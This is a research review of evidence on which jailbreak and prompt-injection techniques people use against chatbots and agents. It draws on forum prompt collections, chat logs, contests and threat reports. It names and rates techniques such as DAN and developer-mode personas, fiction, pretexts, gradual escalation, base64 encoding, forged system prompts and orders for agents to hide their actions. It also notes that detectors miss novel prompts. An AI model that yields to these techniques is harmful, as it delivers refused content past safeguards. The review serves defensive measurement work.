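Forums over-represent reusable prompts, because a template that works on any question is worth posting, while someone who persuaded a model in their own words has little to pass on. *Do Anything Now* (2023) sorted shared jailbreak prompts into 131 groups of similar texts, of which about 91% contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in one of these small groups over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared those in a larger group over 208 days. A few groups were therefore shared much more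 widely than the rest, but the number of accounts that posted a prompt doesn't show how many people used it.

The choice of forum also matters. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across online communities and found that 42.9% first appeared on Discord, a chat platform. A researcher who searched only Reddit and GitHub would have found those late or not at all.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used archived vote counts from JailbreakChat, a website that ranked jailbreak prompts, to estimate how often each prompt was used. They assumed that half of all users pick a prompt in proportion to its votes, and the other half in proportion to how fast its votes are growing. They then drew a simulated sample of 3,000 attempts from 76 prompts. The sample is reasonable for testing a detector, but any concentration measured in it would largely reflect the assumption about how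 users pick prompts.

Piet and colleagues also cleaned a second collection, from forums and prompt-sharing sites. They removed 1,036 of its 2,674 prompts because they were long role-play scenarios, each written for one purpose, and removed others after manual review. This suited their goal of finding universal jailbreaks, but it took out many of the one-off prompts that would make up a long tail of texts.

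Contests and bug bounties attract skilled people and pay for jailbreaks that are new, or at least still work. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, expert testers at British and American government institutes, and academic papers. Of these, 19 disguise the request and the answer with ciphers. The two most-used prompts in WildChat, by contrast, were both personas written in plain language. But rewarding novelty doesn't always lead people to use more varied techniques. In the contest that Giarrusso and colleagues analysed, 51% of the conversations used impersonation or fiction. Their data includes failed attempts, which a list of accepted bounty submissions leaves out, and that may explain part of the difference.

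Companies that publish threat reports can include only the attempts they caught, and they choose cases that are serious, unusual or useful as a warning. Someone who pastes an old persona prompt and gets a refusal is unlikely to appear in these reports, so they are better evidence of the techniques used by determined attackers than of how common those techniques are.

Academic papers have to report something new, so a list of published attacks will have a long tail of techniques even if users mostly reuse a few. Papers can also make a technique look more common than it is. The automated attack GCG is prominent in the papers that Iyer and colleagues examined, probably because researchers use it as a standard comparison. Piet and colleagues left attacks of this kind out of their dataset because they require a lot of resources and expertise and are less common in practice.

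Detectors affect nearly all the other sources, because people use them to find the attempts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested Qwen3Guard-8B, a model that screens prompts. The model caught 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 that the researchers had written. At those rates, if a log contained 500 attempts of each sort, the detector would find 455 of the familiar ones and 169 of the new ones. An analyst who saw only the detected attempts would conclude that 73% were familiar, when the true share in the log was 50%. The new prompts placed harmful requests in professional settings, so the drop may partly reflect that style rather than novelty.

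A second detector helps, but not enough. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors on their logs. One flagged 8.1% of user messages and the other 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both, and a manual check suggested that most of the messages flagged by only one were toxic. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* started with conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, then kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer from a small, lightly trained model. Its thousands of clusters therefore leave out any technique that the tool missed or that failed on that model.

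Papers and bounties are biased toward rare techniques, while detectors and template collections are biased toward common ones. A technique family that is common in both kinds of source is probably common among real attempts. Being common in both is stronger evidence than having a very high share in any one source.

### What an ideal dataset would hold

The ideal dataset would start from a random sample of all conversations with several companies' models over at least a year. It would include failed attempts and whole conversations, because gradual escalation can't be seen in a single message. Each record would have a date, a code that links conversations from the same account without identifying anyone, the model version, and the defences in place at the time. It would also show whether the attempt worked and, if not, which defence stopped it. Two people would independently label every technique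 in each attempt, using a list fixed in advance that includes an "other" category.

Jailbreak attempts are rare in ordinary traffic, so labelling a purely random sample would waste most of the effort. It is better to label many of the conversations that detectors flag and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weight the results. Suppose a company has a million conversations and its detectors flag 10,000, of which 8,000 are real attempts. It then labels 5,000 of the other 990,000 at random and finds five more. Each of those five represents 198 conversations, so the detectors have missed about 990 attempts, or 11% of the total. That estimate is rough because it rests on only five cases, but the company can start to check whether the missed attempts use different techniques from the ones it caught.

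Only developers could produce this measurement, because only they hold the traffic. Piet and colleagues write that user traffic would give the most accurate test of a detector, but that privacy restrictions make it unavailable. Asking for consent, as WildChat did, solves the privacy problem but changes who takes part. A developer could avoid both problems by labelling conversations internally and publishing only the number of attempts and accounts for each family. It would have to label conversations as they came in, since companies may delete the data quickly. Companies would also need to use the same list of families so that their figures could be added together. An outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute could check a sample of the labels.

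Developers have a fair reason to hesitate to publish success rates for each technique, because attackers could use them to choose techniques. Counts of attempts alone reveal much less and would be enough to calculate all four measures.

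## What ordinary users try, in forum prompts and chat logs

Researchers outside the AI companies can see what ordinary users try in two main ways, by collecting prompts that people post online or by reading chats that people have agreed to make public. Most of this material dates from 2023 and early 2024, when the target was usually GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so it mainly shows how people tried to jailbreak early chatbots.

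### Prompts shared on forums

*Do Anything Now*, a study by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and NetApp, collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit communities, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly from labels that users had added, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass". Three people then independently labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

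The researchers looked for prompts that were versions of one another by comparing every pair by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs whose similarity was above 0.5, which kept only about one in 220 of the possible links. An algorithm then found 131 groups of closely linked prompts in the resulting network. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, so the choice of algorithm made little difference, though a different similarity cut-off might have.

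Only eleven groups contained nine or more prompts. The most widely shared told ChatGPT that it was running in a "developer mode", and 40 of the 803 accounts that posted any jailbreak (5%) posted versions of it. The account totals for all eleven groups add up to 284, and some accounts may be counted more than once, so at least 519 accounts (65%) posted nothing from any of these groups. But ten of the eleven stayed in circulation for at least four months. The original DAN prompt and its close variants appeared from January to October 2023.

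The forum prompts have a long tail of different wordings, but their techniques look much less varied. Four groups belong to the persona and fiction family. The DAN group has ChatGPT play a character who ignores the rules, and another has it play two characters, one of whom always contradicts the other's polite answers. A third sets up an imaginary computer inside a fictional world, and a fourth calls for every answer to be a story. Two more groups imitate authority or policy, either by declaring the conversation exempt from the usual ethical rules or by replacing the developer's instructions with new ones. The developer-mode prompts combine a claim of special privileges, an order to ignore earlier instructions, and a demand that the model make up an answer if it doesn't have one.

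The researchers also used an embedding model to map the prompts by meaning. Most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character. This suggests that persona and fiction techniques were common in the small groups too, but it is only a rough indication because the researchers didn't label the techniques in all 1,405 prompts.

The less popular prompts worked almost as well as the popular ones. The researchers tried both on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred the model from answering. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the eleven large groups got an answer 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for 129 prompts from smaller groups. Asking without a jailbreak worked 41.0% of the time, largely because the model readily answered questions on forbidden topics such as political lobbying and financial advice.

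In November 2023 OpenAI released a new version, and the success rates fell to 10.3% for the large groups and 16.2% for the small ones. Plain questions still worked 41.6% of the time, so adding a popular jailbreak now made an answer less likely. The new version refused to add one and one when the sum came with a jailbreak that had stopped working, so OpenAI had probably found a way to recognise the jailbreak prompts, whatever the question. But three prompts from the small groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time, and putting typos in 10% of the words raised the best popular prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

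Most people who posted jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 632 shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 posted over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Some of the dedicated posters didn't want a large audience. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because people on Discord had asked each other not to spread it.

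### Thousands of techniques in the chat logs

Chat logs show what people sent to a model, which forum posts can't. In 2024, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* took 16,854 prompts from two collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from about 210,000 users, many of them visitors to a site for comparing anonymous models. Using GPT-4 and a clustering program, the researchers found 5,688 clusters of techniques in the prompts. They ran the same procedure on several other collections.

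| Collection | Prompts | Clusters | Technique mentions | Mentions per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 2,526 | 43,220 | 5.49 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 3,903 | 62,218 | 6.93 |
| Both chat logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 105,438 | 6.26 |
| DAN collection of shared jailbreaks | 666 | 510 | 4,378 | 6.57 |
| HH-RLHF (safety training data) | 500 | 66 | 884 | 1.77 |

This is the strongest public evidence for a long tail. The two logs also overlap little. Their separate cluster counts add up to 6,429, only 741 more than the combined count. If a cluster means the same thing in each row, 87% of the clusters appeared in only one log.

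However, a count of clusters doesn't show how often people used each one. Suppose the 35 techniques the researchers defined by hand made up 90% of mentions. The other 10% would be about 10,500 mentions, enough to give each of the remaining 5,653 clusters nearly two. There would still be 5,688 clusters, even though 35 techniques covered almost everything people did. The small overlap between the logs would also make sense, because a technique that appears only once or twice is unlikely to appear in both.

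The method could also have inflated the count. The researchers asked GPT-4 to look for new techniques as well as known ones in every prompt, and a model given that instruction will usually report something new. The clustering could then have failed to merge different descriptions of the same trick. The paper's examples of new techniques include opening with a content warning, blaming the model for not complying, and presenting the harm as humour. Someone using broader categories might not count any of these as new.

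The HH-RLHF row gives some idea of how serious the problem is. According to WildTeaming, this collection isn't adversarial enough to make models robust, yet GPT-4 found an average of 1.77 techniques per prompt in it. Some of these may be real, but if GPT-4 finds nearly two techniques in a fairly plain harmful question, some of the six it found in a typical chat prompt are probably just features of how people write.

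The researchers also conclude that chat users employ a richer set of techniques than other sources contain. The table only weakly supports this, because the number of clusters grows with the number of prompts, and the chat logs supplied 25 times as many prompts as the DAN collection. The DAN collection produced more than twice as many clusters per prompt, but that comparison isn't fair either, since the first few hundred prompts from any source will contain most of the common techniques. A better comparison would take random samples of 666 prompts from the logs and count the clusters in each.

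Other choices would have made the count too low. WildTeaming used only single-exchange conversations, so gradual escalation over several turns could not appear. Its sample also seems to leave out a lot of copying. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of just seven prompts in WildChat, more than the 8,981 prompts WildTeaming took from the same source. WildTeaming must have left out some of those copies, and probably most of them, since a sample consisting almost entirely of seven prompts could hardly produce 3,903 clusters.

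The WildTeaming result is good evidence that chat users word and embellish their jailbreaks in thousands of ways. It doesn't help much in estimating how many attempts a short list of technique families would cover, because that requires the share of prompts that use each family.

### Copied prompts that weren't on the public lists

People may also copy prompts that no researcher has collected. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for finding these. The tool maps conversations so that similar ones are close together, and places 666 known jailbreak prompts on the same map. An analyst can then look for clusters of successful attempts far from any known prompt. Nine experts tried the tool, and the paper describes what two of them found.

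One expert examined 399 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M between English-speaking users and GPT-4 in which the user's or the model's text had been flagged. A cluster of 28 conversations stood out. The model had produced flagged text in 25 of them, and many began with nearly the same words. In the one the expert opened, the user told the model to start with a content warning and then described the setting for a sexual story. The text shared no long passages with the known prompts, but the expert searched online and found that an earlier paper had described it.

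This may be the same trick as the content warning that WildTeaming, which drew on the same log, lists among its new techniques. If so, a technique that looks like part of the long tail was, at least in this log, a piece of text that people used repeatedly. But all 28 conversations may have come from one person.

The other expert searched WildChat for conversations in which the model refused at first but later gave in, and found 503. The conversations in one cluster opened with the same greeting and asked ChatGPT to adopt the same sexual persona. Again, the text had no long overlap with the known prompts, but the technique was old. In one conversation, the user sent the same prompt again after a refusal, and the model complied. In another, the user reminded the model of its character whenever it started to refuse.

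These two cases are hand-picked, so they don't indicate how common such prompts are, but they show that a prompt can be new to a public list and still be a copy, and that an unfamiliar text can use a well-known technique.

### Newer studies, mostly of older chats

For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) combined six public collections into a set of 2.2 million conversations. About 90% came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the rest from a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations, a volunteer project and two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. The researchers analysed a sample of about 104,000 conversations to see whether jailbreak attempts are more complex than ordinary conversations. Their measures included length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how compressible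 the text was, and how easily a language model could predict it.

The comparison between groups used Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means that every member of one group scores higher than every member of the other. The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20, so a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from an ordinary conversation about 60% of the time.

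Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if a toxicity detector flagged what the user wrote, whatever the user was trying to do. This definition would include someone who swore at the chatbot, and would probably miss someone who politely claimed to be a chemistry teacher and asked about nerve agents. About 5% of the 2.2 million conversations met the definition, and many of them may have involved no technique at all. It isn't surprising that they resemble ordinary conversations, and the resemblance doesn't show that ordinary users rarely try anything sophisticated.

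The result has almost no bearing on reuse, because the measures score each conversation's text separately. A thousand copies of one persona prompt could get the same average as a thousand original prompts of similar style. Creo and colleagues also report that none of their measures follows a power law, and take this as a sign of natural limits on jailbreaks. That finding describes the spread of complexity scores, not how often people use each technique, and a log in which ten techniques made up 99% of attempts could produce it too.

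The study suggests that ordinary users seldom paste in the near-gibberish strings that automated attacks such as GCG produce. If these strings had been common in the flagged conversations, the study's measure of predictability should have detected them, because they are extremely hard to predict. In WildTeaming's attacks on Vicuna-7B, GCG's prompts had an average perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model) of about 4,060, compared with about 9 for WildTeaming's own prompts in normal English.

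Creo and colleagues also found that the complexity of what WildChat users wrote stayed about the same from April 2023 to April 2024. But *Do Anything Now* found that jailbreak prompts on the forums got longer over 2023, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Perhaps a small number of enthusiasts rewrote their prompts after each update while most users carried on as before. The chat study's broad definition of a jailbreak could also explain the difference, because it would hide changes among the few people who used elaborate prompts.

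*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) used a language model to sort WildChat's 573,453 English conversations and found that 34% asked for some kind of fiction, including role-play and fan fiction. Fiction made up about 71% of the conversations labelled toxic and 90% of the sexually explicit ones. The study was not about jailbreaks, but its results affect how to interpret any finding from WildChat.

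Many of these users probably just wanted a story. A labeller could easily record "fiction" as the technique when someone asks for an erotic story, just as they would when someone uses a novel to disguise a request for weapon-making instructions. Fiction may therefore look more dominant in WildChat than it would among people who want dangerous information. Persona prompts aren't affected in the same way, because telling ChatGPT to become a character without rules is a way round a refusal even when the user only wants a story.

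A few users also produce most of the activity. In the fiction conversations, 2% of users produced more than 80% of the total. When Gupta and colleagues limited the whole sample to one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%. They don't give similar figures for jailbreaks, but any ranking of techniques by conversation count could change just as much.

Both of these studies use WildChat conversations that ended by May 2024, but a few newer sources use other data. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) contains 609 test prompts made from conversations that people had posted on a Korean site similar to Reddit. The users were testing or playing games with a social chatbot, and some tried to start sexual conversations or to "tame" it. They were sharing their own exchanges rather than templates for others to use. The collection doesn't measure how common each technique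 is, because people chose which conversations to post and the study was designed to test whether models could recognise what the users were trying to do.

Gupta and colleagues point out that recent OpenAI and Anthropic reports on how people use their models don't mention erotic content, even though other evidence suggests that it is common. Wanting such content is one of the main reasons people try to get around refusals, so usage figures that leave it out would be of little help here.

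The forums are also becoming harder to study. The Reddit community r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when *Do Anything Now* collected its data, and more than 229,000 when Reddit shut it down in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). At the same time, the social network X was changing its rules to make jailbreaking a punishable offence. If the members have moved to private groups, public posts from 2026 will be a less complete record than those from 2023.

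### Copying and improvising

Far more people used the famous prompts than posted them. The DAN group on the forums came from 39 accounts, but 531 users pasted a DAN prompt into WildChat, which was only one small chatbot site. In r/ChatGPTJailbreak, 183 accounts, or about 1.4% of the membership, posted the jailbreak prompts that the researchers collected. The other members may have copied prompts, written their own or only read the posts. Some sites made copying very easy. JailbreakChat, for example, put the prompts with the most votes at the top of the page, as Piet and colleagues describe.

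Copying therefore explains much of the concentration in the logs, but this doesn't mean that most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot copy a prompt. The user counts for WildChat's seven most prominent jailbreaks add up to 1,297, and the full log has 204,736 IP addresses, so at most about 0.6% of its users tried any of the seven.

That is a small number compared with what people report in surveys. In Grosse and Ebert's British survey, about a quarter of regular chatbot users said they had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. If the same were true of WildChat users, more than 50,000 of them would have tried, and those who used the seven famous prompts would make up under 3% of that group. Even if the rate were a tenth as high, they would make up about a quarter. This calculation is rough because the survey asked about people's whole experience with chatbots, while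 many WildChat users may have visited once, and one person can have several internet addresses. People could also copy other prompts. Still, it seems likely that most people who tried just reworded the question, argued or made up a story of their own.

A few hundred people repeatedly pasting the same prompts could account for a large share of jailbreak attempts, even if many more people each improvised once or twice. If so, a company that blocked the popular templates could see a big drop in attempts while affecting only a small minority of the people making them.

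Many users also adapt prompts that someone else wrote, changing the name of the character, adding a rule or removing a paragraph that no longer works. The groups of similar texts on the forums consist largely of such variants. People reuse their own writing as well. Gupta and colleagues describe a WildChat user who sent more than 30 versions of one time-travel story, adding or changing a few details each time. Someone could easily do the same with a jailbreak.

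Improvised prompts might still fall into the same few families, because inventing a character or an excuse takes no special skill and anyone who has seen a DAN prompt knows the idea. Experiments such as the one with 92 participants in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) can study how people come up with jailbreaks, while WildChat could show what improvisers try in practice. A researcher could remove everything that closely matches a known template, take one conversation from each remaining user who tried to get round a refusal, and have two people label the techniques from a fixed list. If persona, fiction and pretext still covered most of what was left, copying alone could not explain the clustering. If they covered less than half, the apparent dominance of a few families among ordinary users would mostly reflect a handful of popular texts.

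## What contestants and paid testers try

In a jailbreaking contest everyone is trying to break the model, so researchers don't have to guess at intent or rely on a detector to find the attempts. The organisers can also keep records of failed attempts, and they know which safeguards each person faced. Chat logs have few of these advantages. But contestants try whatever the rules reward, which may not be what they would try outside the contest.

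### How prizes and rules change the mix

Prizes can encourage people to vary their attacks or to repeat them. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests on a platform called Arena, and its *Test Safety at Scale* says that participants are "incentivized to find what's novel". But in a 2025 contest with a prize pool of $171,800, Gray Swan also rewarded people for finding many successful attacks. Once someone has a template that works, the easiest way to get more successful attacks is to try it on the next model. The speed bonuses in Gray Swan's weekly contest, *Proving Ground*, also give people a reason to start with whatever worked the week before.

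Contest rules also affect which techniques appear in the results. In one challenge, Gray Swan counted an exploit only if it passed every test case for a behaviour, which favoured robust strategies over prompts that worked by luck. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a contest that accepted only English entries because the judges had trouble grading languages such as Japanese and Korean. Its results therefore can't show how many people would have tried switching languages.

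Contests also fix the target and the goal. Someone at home who gets a refusal can give up or try another chatbot, but a contestant who wants the points has to keep going, and so probably tries more techniques.

### A contest with labelled failures

Giarrusso and colleagues ran their contest at Sapienza University of Rome, where 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model developed at the same university. The students worked mostly in Italian on nine tasks. Some tasks had familiar jailbreak goals, such as getting information that could cause physical harm. In others, students tried to bring out gender bias, make the model invent facts, or extract a secret word from the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions.

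The researchers labelled the techniques in all 1,364 conversations, which averaged about three prompts each. The attack succeeded in 185 of them, or 13.6%.

| Family | Conversations | Share of all | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 51.0% | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 45.7% | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 21.2% | 38 | 13.1% |
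| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 14.5% | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11 | 11.0% |
| *No technique* | 110 | 8.1% | 7 | 6.4% |
| *Automatic attacks* | 51 | 3.7% | 12 | 23.5% |

Goal conflict gives the model competing instructions, such as to ignore its rules or to begin its answer with a set phrase. Cognitive overload buries the request in a long or complicated task. Data poisoning here includes gradual escalation, false facts and planted examples of compliance.

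Two families stand out. Because a conversation can have several labels, the two together could cover between 51% and 88% of all conversations. The upper limit includes every conversation outside the last two rows. Anyone could calculate the exact figure from the public dataset, and it would be more useful than either family's separate share.

The "no technique" row covers 110 conversations in which students simply asked for what they wanted. Giarrusso and colleagues describe it as a category for successes, but it must include failures, since only seven of the conversations succeeded. Excluding these plain requests, which are not jailbreak attempts, raises the share of impersonation and fiction to 55.5%. They also serve as a baseline, with a success rate of 6.4%, compared with 14.2% for conversations that used some technique.

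These results come from one class attacking one small model. Students on the same course may know the same tricks, and they had little time to develop new ones. The contest is good evidence that people under time pressure use personas and stories, but weaker evidence about what determined attackers do.

### Popular techniques and successful ones

Data poisoning had the highest success rate in Rome, at 17.2%, compared with 15.1% for impersonation and fiction, the most common family. Goal conflict was the second most common but ranked fifth in success. There were so few successes that chance could easily explain the two-point gap between data poisoning and the most common family. The gap between data poisoning and encoding is less likely to be due to chance, but it is the largest of 21 possible comparisons between the seven families. With that many comparisons, a large gap is more likely to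 appear by chance.

One technique, gradual escalation, accounts for data poisoning's lead. The students used it alone in 36 conversations, and 12 of these (33%) succeeded. The other 162 conversations in the family had a success rate of 13.6%, the same as the contest as a whole. A company that looked only at the family's rate might start defending against false facts and planted examples instead of gradual escalation.

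Old attacks also worked better than most of what the students made up, though few students used them. The students couldn't run automated searches, but they could paste in trigger phrases that earlier researchers had found that way, and these had the highest success rate in the table. DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations.

Popularity and success match more closely among prompts that people share online. For *Don't Listen To Me*, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Wisconsin–Madison collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and websites and sorted them into five categories. They tested the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, and counted any answer other than a refusal as a success.

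| Category | Prompts | Share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating another AI model | 218 | 49% | 27% |
| Role play | 141 | 31% | 24% |
| Dictating the form of the answer | 42 | 9% | 20% |
| Combinations | 37 | 8% | 29% |
| Disguised intent | 10 | 2% | 21% |

The first two categories hold 80% of the prompts, and nearly all of these would count as persona and fiction techniques. The researchers excluded prompts with negative votes, which removed many that forum users thought were useless. That would tend to bring the success rates closer together. Combinations were uncommon but did best, and supplied two of the four prompts that worked reliably on all three models.

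A technique's success rate also depends on the target. Encoding came last in Rome, but it did well in a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that the 217 active players reliably got past filters by putting requests into base64, a standard text encoding, or JSON, a format for structured data. They give no counts for individual techniques, so the success rates can't be compared directly. Encoding probably worked in the contest because many of the filters looked for patterns in the text, which an encoding removes. Minerva may have been too small to decode some of the requests.

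### What people come up with on their own

The forum collection contains only ten prompts that disguise the user's intent, the category closest to a pretext. People use pretexts much more when they have to invent their own prompts. The technique that students in Rome most often used alone was to present the request as harmless, for instance as academic research. It was used by 36 of the 48 students and was the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks. A pretext usually has to fit the request, so people have less reason to post one on a forum.

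To study how people arrive at these ideas, the researchers in the second half of *Don't Listen To Me* asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half said they knew little about jailbreaking. Everyone could try as often as they liked. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly, which never worked. Another common first step, adding a line that told the model to override its restrictions, also failed. Many novices then found working jailbreaks, but some never did. The self-described experts had more successes, and 41 of them imitated existing prompts to some degree, often reusing names such as DAN.

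The novices' prompts were more varied than the experts', possibly because they had seen fewer examples. Some novices came up with a pattern that the researchers had not found in the forum collection, claiming that the model had to help to keep someone safe. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer. The researchers classed it under an existing category, disguised intent. This is what one would expect if a few families dominate partly because they are easy to think of, and not only because people copy each other.

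Professional testers also relied on a few tactics, but changed them to suit the defence. In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a study from the data company Scale AI in which experienced testers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes per attempt. They succeeded on 52% to 88% of the requests, depending on the defence, and more than 90% of the successes took more than one turn.

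After each success, the tester chose one dominant tactic from a list of seven. Against each defence, the three most common tactics accounted for between 70% and 85% of the successes, compared with 43% if the successes had been spread evenly. Li and colleagues single out three tactics that worked against all four defences: disguising the request, building up to it through harmless-looking turns, and asking directly. The published dataset contains 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, after the researchers removed many on biological, chemical and cyber topics. It leaves out failed attempts, so readers can't calculate how often each tactic worked.

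The testers' comments explain some of the differences between defences. One defence made the model produce gibberish when it came near a forbidden subject, and testers got round this by inventing words for the forbidden terms. Another tester had relied on telling the model that everything meant its opposite, but this hardly worked on the next defence, so the tester asked for a mocking tone instead. Several reported that fiction, one of their first choices, was less useful than usual.

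### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 Arena challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. In the newest, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that broke the model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The totals shown with the challenge are 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks. Only about a quarter of the participants broke anything, though the average across all participants was more than 1,200 attempts each. Even at a 0.3% success rate, that many attempts would produce three or four breaks.

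Gray Swan also publishes separate tests of jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical weapons. A single attempt had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. The tracker doesn't give counts of techniques, so we can't yet tell from the largest collection of attempts whether they cluster.

Earlier Arena contests offer more detail, but they targeted AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a code editor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month-long contest in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. One of the most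 common strategies was to imitate or replace the system prompt, and versions of it worked on every model. Other strategies were to plant fake reasoning for the model to continue, or to pretend that a new session had begun.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted techniques in a later contest. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, not counting exact duplicates, on 13 models. These were all indirect prompt injections, so they aren't jailbreak attempts in the strict sense, but no other large contest has published such detailed figures. The researchers used language models and clustering to sort the attacks into nearly 1,000 groups and then into 27 strategies. Attempts used four strategies on average.

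| Strategy | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing that there is a valid reason | 51% | 3.5% |
| Ordering the agent to keep the action hidden | 44% | 3.0% |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 41% | 3.4% |
| Embedding the instruction in legitimate content | 38% | 3.4% |
| Imitating a system prompt | 30% | 3.6% |
| Claiming urgency | 24% | 3.3% |
| Redefining words | 13% | 1.9% |
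| Planting fake reasoning | 5% | 4.3% |
| Framing the task as a simulation, game or fiction | 3% | 3.7% |

The ten most common strategies account for 76% of all the labels, about twice the share they would have if all 27 were equally common. The labels are therefore clearly concentrated, but in very different strategies from those most common in Rome. Simulation, games and fiction appear in only 3% of attempts. An instruction hidden in an email or a web page has to look like something the agent should act on, and a forged command does that better than a story.

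The second row largely reflects the contest's rules. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user, so contestants had a reason to ask for secrecy. A criminal might also want secrecy, but someone trying to get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot wouldn't need it.

Fake reasoning had the highest success rate, but few people used it. Redefining words appeared in more than twice as many attempts as fake reasoning but worked less than half as often. Otherwise, success rates varied little, with 24 of the 27 strategies between 3.0% and 4.3%. Because most attempts combined several strategies, each strategy's rate partly reflects the others used with it, and the true differences may be larger.

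The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the table mostly describes their habits. Dziemian and colleagues point out that one person can send many attempts built on the same strategy, and they did not correct for this.

### Winning attacks on other models

Dziemian and colleagues also grouped successful attacks with nearly identical text. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person and all based on a simulated environment with fake controls. With minor changes, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Few attempts used simulation, but it produced the most reusable template. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a similar template from the spring 2025 contest, with a blank for the harmful task. That template succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, but most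 successful attacks in that contest were specific to one model and task.

To see how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 contest models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant contest model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, suggests that the widely transferable attacks may exploit weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

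Transfer gives attackers good reason to reuse an attack that has beaten a strong model, but it doesn't show how many do. The researchers also reran only selected successful attacks, and some of those failed against the model they had originally beaten. An attacker who copies a successful prompt may therefore need several tries, even against the same model.

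## What criminals and state-backed groups try

Criminals and government hackers only need the work done, so unlike contestants in jailbreaking competitions, they don't have to beat a particular model. They can use a different model, a stolen account or a request that no safeguard blocks. Developers' threat reports are a good source on these groups because developers can read the conversations and can sometimes identify the user. But the reports mostly cover what the attackers did with the model, and often leave out how they got it to comply.

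### From copied prompts to cover stories

In January 2025, Google described how state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had misused its chatbot, Gemini. None had found a new technique, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes the jailbreak attempts as "basic and based on publicly available prompts".

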